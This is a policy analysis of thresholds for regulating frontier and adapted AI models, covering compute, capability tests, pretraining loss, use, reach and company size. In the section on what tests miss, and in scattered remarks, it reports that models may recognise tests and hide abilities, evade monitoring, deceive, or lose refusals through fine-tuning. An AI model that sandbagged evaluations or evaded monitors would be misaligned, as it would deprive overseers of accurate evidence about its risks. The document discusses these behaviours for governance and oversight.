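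Someone also has to choose a cut-off score, because no score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. When a result falls near the cut-off, the Frontier Model Forum's members consider whether it calls for deeper testing. Someone has to run the tests too. The developer knows the model best but wants it to pass, so the forum recommends separating the staff who test a model from those who build it. An outside tester would need the developer to grant access.

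Finally, the rule has to specify when to test again. Any further training changes the model's weights, so earlier test results may no longer hold. But a company that updates its customer-service model every month can't run a threat simulation each time. A workable rule would need a quick check after each modification and a more thorough test only when the quick check finds a possible problem.

### Designation by the European Commission

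Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, and the number of business and individual users.

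The criterion on evaluations covers how many tasks the model can do without more training, how easily it learns new ones, how independently it works and which tools it can use. The Commission can therefore consider improvements that need no training compute, such as a connection to a web browser. The one-third rule for modifiers doesn't count these improvements. However, the annex gives no scores or weights for the criteria, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

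Designation could be hard to apply to an adapted model. Suppose a team in Warsaw fine-tunes a model using 1% of the compute that trained the original, and the result is alarmingly good at hacking. The Commission could designate the model, but the duties fall on its provider, and the team is not a provider under the one-third rule. The underlying test for becoming a provider is whether the change to the model was significant, and the Commission could argue that any change big enough to justify designation must meet it. But it has told adapters that they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original compute.

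Any classification also gives companies a reason to avoid the more heavily regulated category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. As one comparison, it describes how Chrysler imported a car as a passenger vehicle to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats so that the car would count as a truck under more lenient environmental rules. A developer could do something similar by submitting a bare model for testing and connecting the tools afterwards.

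### Capability levels and combined scores

Several large companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks with their own capability triggers. Each describes abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. When tests indicate that a model has reached such a level, the company must add safeguards or reassess the risk. One such level is OpenAI's "High" rating, which even the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did not reach. The company chooses the ability, the test and the cut-off, and usually runs the test. A team that downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them has made no such commitment.

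Regulators could instead use a general score that combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger scores 73%, but one that is five units above the difficulty scores 99% and one that is four units above scores 98%. Easy tests therefore say almost nothing about strong models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, it can place a model on the common scale even if nobody has run it on every benchmark.

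The result is still uncertain, especially for the small open-weight models that most countries adapt. Epoch AI publishes an interval around each score.

| Model | Adapted version | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | None described here | 127.7 | 114.7 to 131.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | BgGPT (Bulgaria) | 122.2 | 109.1 to 125.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 (Singapore), Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | 119.5 | 103.5 to 122.7 |
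| Mistral 7B | Bielik (Poland) | 111.2 | 93.9 to 116.7 |

The interval for Gemma 2 9B is 19 points wide, which is more than frontier models gain in a year. An index could not show whether an ordinary fine-tune had made such a model a few points more able. Scores for strong models are uncertain too. If a law set its trigger at 145, nobody could be sure whether it covered Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which scores 145.3, with an interval from 142.0 to 147.8.

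The index also has more than one version. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page from the same set of online notes. A law would have to specify which version applied, and a company's private benchmarks would be a poor choice because outsiders cannot check them.

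### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using it to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. It is the average

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen and p(i) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.1, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

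Pachocki expected further transformative abilities as loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but he did not know what they would be. He suggested several milestones for moving past a common limit, including a replacement for current methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI supported the proposal with loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. But a model's loss can reveal little about its ability. In the same data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another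 post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan accepted that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets out three flaws he found in using loss as the basis for a limit.

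- It misses reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.
- Companies could evade it almost for free, by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as able.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

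*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second point with the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens.

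Differences between tokenizers can distort comparisons of loss per token even if no company cheats. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look much closer to any common limit. A third party could correct for this by measuring every model on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy.

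The gap left by reinforcement learning is harder to close, but it can be measured. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 against loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still thought such a limit worth having. They worried more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit and jump ahead once it was lifted.

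Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that one number is not enough and plans to watch AI's share of the development work and the quality of monitoring. These measures describe companies that build frontier models, and most would be meaningless for a university that adapts one.

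Loss does have one advantage for countries that adapt open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can calculate it, as Ivanov did without asking the developers, whereas a base model's training compute is often a trade secret. A regulator in Jakarta could use loss to rank the base models its developers download. But it couldn't use that loss to tell what the developers then did, because a base model's loss is the same whether they fine-tune it on good advice or bad.

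### What the tests miss

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, because a more patient or skilful person might get a dangerous answer where the testers failed. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning gpt-oss with OpenAI's best methods before testing it. That is the most convincing approach available, but it works only while the tester is at least as skilled as the attackers. OpenAI could assume this in 2025, but a ministry testing a fine-tune of the same model probably couldn't.

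Models can also do worse on a test than they would in use. Some recognise when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this to become more common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities, and notice tests more often, than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training made its models safer or only taught them to pass behavioural tests. As a partial answer, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors briefly train the model on the task to bring out abilities it has been hiding. This works better against a reluctant model than against one that has learned to recognise auditors.

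Timing matters most for those who train the largest models, because a capability test comes too late to protect the weights during training. Companies can test partly trained versions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark results may not be very informative before fine-tuning. Timing is less of a problem for adapters, who start from a model that can already be tested and train it for only days, so a test before release delays them only a little. If they plan to publish the weights, they have to test before release, because downloaded files can't be recalled.

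Cut-offs also go out of date. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, when researchers published it in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legislator who had chosen 85% in 2020 would have had a sensible trigger for about three years, after which the exam was barely useful for distinguishing leading models.

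Harder exams help for a while, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that developers may soon have no test that leading models reliably fail. Companies rely on such tests to show that a model is below some level of danger, which is part of how they justify releasing it. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet.

Alternatively, a law can compare each model with the most advanced models of its time, as the AI Act does. This trigger never goes out of date, but it stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as useful for that in 2029, when it is far behind the frontier and the Commission no longer has grounds to treat it as one of the most advanced. By then it will also be cheap to run and fine-tune. For adapted models, an absolute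 cut-off on a few dangerous abilities seems better, even if someone has to keep rewriting the tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The hardest part may be interpreting the results. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing.

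Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The conclusion therefore depended on a judgement about the models' capability, which could be wrong if the models had hidden abilities.

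More access did not settle whether models had crossed a threshold. For a second review in November, on AI that automates AI research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research in the same Risk Report.

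METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check the reasoning. A regulator in a country without a frontier developer would know even less if it tried to judge a frontier model in absolute terms.

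### Comparing an adapted model with its base

A regulator of adapted models can ask the narrower question of whether fine-tuning made a model more dangerous, by running the same tests on the base and modified versions. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. Companies use it to clear a new model by showing that it is weaker than one they already consider safe, or about as capable as a model whose safeguards it will share. The second argument often fails for adapted models, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards without changing the model's capabilities.

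Chance makes the comparison harder than it looks. Suppose the base model answers 100 of 200 biology questions correctly and the modified one answers 112, a rise from 50% to 56%. Each score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.05

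or 5 percentage points. The rise of 6 points is only 1.2 standard errors. Two equally able models would differ by that much or more about 23% of the time, so the result is not evidence of a new skill. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, the modified model would need roughly 120 correct answers.

| Questions in the test | Standard error of the difference | Smallest rise that would count as evidence |
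|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

The regulator would need about 1,100 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 6 points. Good questions about dangerous skills are scarce, since only specialists can write them and they stop being useful once published.

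A regulator can get a more precise comparison from the same 200 questions by comparing the two models' answers question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Suppose the modified model gained 16 questions that the base got wrong and lost 4 that the base got right. The net gain is still 12, but its standard error is now √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 questions, so the gain is 2.7 standard errors and probably real. If the modified model had gained 42 and lost 30, the standard error would be 8.5 questions and the same net gain would again be inconclusive. This method suits adapters because a lightly fine-tuned model should give mostly the same answers as its base.

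Large effects are easy to detect. In the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, training on harmless English data raised the share of 440 harmful requests that the small Gemma model complied with from 30.2% to 65.5%. The small Llama model's share rose from 34.5% to 38.4%. If each result is treated as a single run, the increase is 11 standard errors for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. A regulator that tested safeguards this way would have detected the change in Gemma but could not have determined whether the change in Llama was real.

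The law also has to say who bears the burden of proof. In the biology example, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 16. If the regulator must prove that the model became more dangerous, the adapter is free to release it. If the adapter must prove that the rise is below 10 points, it cannot do so, though it may have done nothing wrong. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. A regulator that tests a harmless model on 20 separate skills or languages, and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

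The choice of test matters more than its length. A trigger based on general ability would flag AI Singapore's gains on Southeast Asian tests, which were the purpose of the project. The tests need to measure dangerous skills and safeguards, in the languages the model will be used in. Skills and safeguards also need separate baselines. The released gpt-oss refused every question about biological threats, so any version that had lost its refusals would appear to have learned a lot of biology. Comparing that version with a version of the base model that also answers everything would show what it learned from fine-tuning.

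Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows only what changed, so an exact copy of a dangerous model would pass. A series of small changes could also pass. If five teams each fine-tune the previous team's model and each adds 6 points on the biology test, each increase may be too small to detect, even though the score rises from 50% to 80% overall. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare each version with the first model in the chain, which it can do if that model's weights are still available to download.

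## Could rules be triggered by use, reach or developer size?

Yes, EU law already attaches duties to particular uses of AI and lets the Commission consider how many users a model has, and California sorts its frontier developers by revenue. Nobody has to test a model to apply these triggers, so they avoid most of the difficulties of capability tests. But the triggers differ greatly in how they treat fine-tuned models. A rule based on use covers even a small adapted model if, for example, a benefits office relies on it. A threshold based on user numbers does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies. A threshold based on a company's size or spending leaves out nearly everyone who adapts a model, though it can cover the developer of the base model.

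### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure, and compares each kind with one from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example in AI | Example from another field | When the fact becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from injury records for firms with ten or fewer employees | Before training |
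| The cost of the model | Training compute, or its price | Permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users, or use in areas such as hiring and health | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After deployment |

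The report advises policymakers to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare startups can use staff size or revenue, while a rule against misuse should use test results. Impact is the better measure for large-scale disruption. However, a fact that emerges only after deployment cannot trigger duties about how the developer collected its training data. Outsiders also need some way to verify whatever fact triggers a rule. If companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may do nothing, and the report cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning.

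### Duties that depend on use

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems separately from general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE. Some systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Others have an intended purpose on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, arrange human oversight and make sure it is accurate and robust.

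Suppose a city council in Poland downloads a 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 1,000 past decisions to recommend who should receive housing benefit. At 5,000 tokens a decision, the training run is the same size as the $2 run priced earlier and uses almost five million times less compute than 10^25 FLOP. Under the one-third rule, the council has no duties for the model. But the system is high-risk because of its purpose, and the council is its provider because it built the system for its own use. A company that fine-tunes a model to suggest anaesthetic doses and sells it to hospitals would be in much the same position.

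Neither would have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Systems with a listed purpose, such as the council's, now have until 2 December 2027, and those that fall under product-safety law have until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

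### Changing someone else's system

Many adapters start from a finished system that another company sells. Under the current text of *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), they become the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on one, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check it must complete before selling the system. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr notes that, under the EU's general product guidance, the modifier does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

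The amount of compute is irrelevant here. Fine-tuning on a few hundred new examples can be a substantial change, and so can a change that involves no training. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system, writes a template of instructions and uses it to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. The one-third rule for models would not apply, because the company has trained nothing.

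Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what the original provider planned for. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge promotions, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the system regularly on the last twelve months of applications, it is less clear whether this counts, even though the results may shift between demographic groups. Customers don't need a new assessment if the vendor covered such retraining in its first one, but they have to do that work themselves if the vendor defined the system narrowly. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

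The new provider also needs information that only the original provider has. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Adapters who download a model rather than buy a system depend on a different paragraph. It requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system that uses it to agree in writing on what information and help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The Polish council could therefore, in principle, ask the developer of its open-weight model for help. But a developer with many thousands of downloads has little reason to negotiate with each user,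 and the article offers no fallback for adapters who get no reply.

### What a rule based on use misses

A system's deployer knows what it is for, but the developer of the underlying model often does not. Even the deployer may be unsure whether a use counts as high-risk. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Human resources staff rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise and compare CVs. It is unclear whether that makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A low bar would turn many ordinary users into providers, which Schnurr thinks would go against the Act's proportionate approach. The difficulty is real, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series containing the paper, would benefit from a high bar.

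A provider can also decide for itself that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The authorities can overrule the decision, but only if they notice the system.

Rules that examine one system at a time can miss risks that arise from how systems interact. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of ward alarms. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its assessment allowed. The scores improve, but the ward system was validated on the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though no vendor has made a substantial modification.

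Use-based rules can be expensive as well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill that legislators were actively considering until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. The EU's list of purposes is more specific, but the assistant that summarises CVs raises a similar problem.

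### Counting a model's users

When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, it must consider the model's reach. Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no set figure.

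The presumption of market impact at 10,000 business customers has a weaker legal effect than the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission when they cross 10^25 FLOP but not when they reach 10,000 business customers, and the Commission only weighs the presumed market impact alongside the other criteria.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies on reach much more directly. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They argue that an unexceptional model can cause widespread harm if many people use it or if institutions build it into their decisions. One of their examples is fake nude images people have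 made with image models well behind the frontier.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) describe how such harm could build up. A chatbot may frame political questions in a slightly slanted way, or treat American customs as normal everywhere. One such conversation has little effect, but millions could shift what a society believes. Röttger and colleagues do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but think its risks are almost certainly materialising already.

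It is debatable whether the AI Act's systemic-risk rules could cover a widely used model without advanced capabilities. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach as one criterion among several, and cite a passage in the preamble that treats a large market impact as an alternative to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition of systemic risk, but they rely on the binding one, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. On that reading, a model without such capabilities would not qualify, however many users it had. The duties also fit popular models poorly, because the EU's code of practice for providers concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, though Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to cover bias too.

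### Open-weight models and their uncounted users

The developer of an open-weight model can't count its users as a chatbot company can, because anyone may download the files and run them elsewhere. Thousands of businesses may depend on a model that has no registered business users, since nobody has to register with the developer. Röttger and colleagues point out that download counts don't show how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them are in the EU. Surveys don't solve the problem either, because most people don't know which version of a model they are talking to.

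Röttger and colleagues propose requiring anyone who hosts models to report each month how many registered users, or unique internet addresses, sent more than a set number of requests to each model. A company offering access through a programming interface would report its customers, and a customer that built an app would report the app's users. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. People who run a model only for themselves would be left out, since Röttger and colleagues expect there to be too few of them to matter.

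They also propose exempting hosts with few users, without setting a cutoff. That exemption could hide how widely an open-weight model is used. Suppose 300 small apps in the EU run the same model with 10,000 users each, and only hosts with more than 50,000 users have to report. The regulator would receive no reports about the model, even though it has three million users. If a closed model had three million users on one website, its host would have to report all of them.

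A national threshold would work better as a share of the population than as a fixed number of users. Bulgaria has fewer than seven million people, so a Bulgarian model that everyone in the country used would still be far below 45 million users. That figure is roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and a tenth of Bulgaria's would be fewer than 700,000 people.

### Duties that apply when a model runs

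If training compute is a poor trigger, regulators could look at the compute used to run a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU's threshold, the American executive order that President Trump revoked, and an emerging UK code with no statutory force, and found that none places a duty on running a model. The American state laws, which are not in that comparison, also count only operations used to make or modify a model. Some rules that are not based on compute do apply to models in use, including the EU's high-risk duties and China's rules for public chatbots.

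Ansari lists 20 technical measures that a regulator could require, in three groups.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Record what a running model does | Counting the tokens in each request; tracing requests to a customer's account |
| Verification | Show that the records are true | Running the model in a sealed part of a chip that can attest to what it ran; proving mathematically which model gave an answer |
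| Enforcement | Limit what the model does | Filtering answers; capping requests; restricting which countries it runs in; shutting it off |

At least one large supplier already sells the basic technology for 15 of the 20 measures, but that does not mean the measures would satisfy a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five. More importantly, the measures work against ordinary users on a platform whose owner cooperates, but none is adequate if a government with strong technical abilities runs the model and wants to evade them.

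Adapted models expose another weakness, because fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Controls on the platform around the model can survive, so an adapter that rents space on a commercial platform would remain subject to its filters and logs, but one with its own machines would not. Ansari's ratings come from commercial suppliers, and Ansari treats models that people run locally as a limit on what the measures can cover.

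A threshold on the total computation used to run a model would not single out the important uses either. If the Polish council processes 100,000 applications a year at 5,000 tokens each, its 70-billion-parameter model performs

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 5,000 × 100,000 = 7 × 10^19 FLOP a year.

A chatbot based on the same model that writes a million answers of 1,000 tokens a day performs about 5 × 10^22 operations, some 700 times as many, even if people mostly ask it for recipes. The compute used to run a model measures how much people use it, so it can roughly substitute for a count of users, but it doesn't show what depends on the answers.

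### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to apply to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows this figure from its own accounts. Legislators can also follow a handful of large companies more easily than changes in how models are made.

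Their main argument is that many risks are not tied to a single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule triggered by one model's compute does not naturally cover either case. A rule for the whole company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as new. The company would regularly report any major new ability or dangerous tendency in its models, and report big decisions between those regular reports.

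A company-wide rule based on AI spending could help countries that adapt models more than a compute threshold does. Google used about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, by the 6PD formula, to pretrain the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that the Singaporean and Indonesian developers built on. That is about 1/23 of the EU's upper threshold and 1/230 of the American one. Google surely spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, so under a company-wide rule it would have to report dangerous abilities in its small models too.

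Developers that adapt existing models would themselves be exempt by a wide margin, so a public laboratory would have no new paperwork. Chip time for the larger SEA-LION model cost about $11,000, roughly 1/90,000 of the $1 billion threshold. SK Telecom's planned training run in South Korea would cost about $3.3 million at the same hourly price, and the company would still be far below the threshold even if staff and experiments cost ten times that.

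A $500 million revenue test, used alone, would very probably cover Indosat, the telecoms operator that helped to make Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, but probably not a startup that adapted the same base model in the same way. The California Report objects to ordinary measures of company size partly because they bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California avoids this problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. A headcount test could instead miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which may look small beside older companies.

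A threshold for AI spending answers those objections, but not the report's other one, that small organisations such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can make influential and possibly risky models. Röttger and colleagues likewise reject company size as a basis for reporting users, because a small host can serve a great many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not worry much that companies would split themselves up to stay under $1 billion, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and so few firms are at the frontier that any attempt would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that for those models "we do not have any very good answer".

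### Models released for no stated purpose

The table applies each trigger to four invented cases.

| Adapted model | Use | Reach | $1 billion in AI spending | $500 million in revenue, used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City council's benefits system | Covered | Too few users | Not covered | Only if the law treats a public budget as revenue |
| Startup's general chatbot with three million EU users | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
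| Telecoms operator's customer-service model | Probably not covered | Depends on the number of users | Not covered | Covered |
| Strong open-weight model with its refusals removed, posted for anyone to download | Not covered | Nobody can count the users | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row contains the main objection to rules based on use. The AI Act's high-risk class depends on an intended purpose, and someone who posts a file for anyone to download may not have one. Schnurr sees a related problem with AI agents that choose their own steps. An agent connected to a company's systems might end up performing a high-risk activity that nobody deployed it for, and Article 25 is not well suited to this. Ball and Ramakrishnan object more broadly that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training. Users can rarely detect these dangers and may be the victims, so it makes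 little sense to place the duties on them.

The usual reply is that the original developer should be responsible for such dangers, in line with the order of duties that Williams and colleagues recommended. This seems right for a base model, since the developer can test it before anyone has chosen a use for it. A company-wide rule would place the duty on the developers best able to carry it out.

The reply is much weaker for changes that others make after release, such as removing a model's refusals, because the original developer can neither see nor undo them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restricting the use and possession of sufficiently powerful models, but warn that this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt that it would work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about using the best models to strengthen critical infrastructure's defences.

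Ordinary criminal law covers some of the remaining cases, because acts such as fraud and distributing child abuse images are illegal whatever tools people use. It can also apply to developers. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had led the model to produce the material. The verdict did not depend on the app's compute, its number of users or the company's revenue. But courts can act only after the harm, and only if investigators can identify who modified the model, which may be impossible when someone has posted the file anonymously and thousands of others have copied it.

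## What can a small regulator enforce?

A small regulator can enforce rules about how organisations in its own country use AI. It can also test open-weight models, because it can download them without the developer's permission. It can do little with a compute threshold if nobody in the country trains models near the threshold. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has far more legal power and staff, and its first months still showed that enforcement takes a lot of work.

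### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained formal powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a series of increasingly severe steps.

| Power | What the AI Office can do | Known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand technical documentation and other evidence of compliance | First requests on 24 August, more in the autumn |
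| Evaluate a model | Obtain access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to test it | None |
| Require measures | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion.

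The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases that these talks don't settle. If a provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

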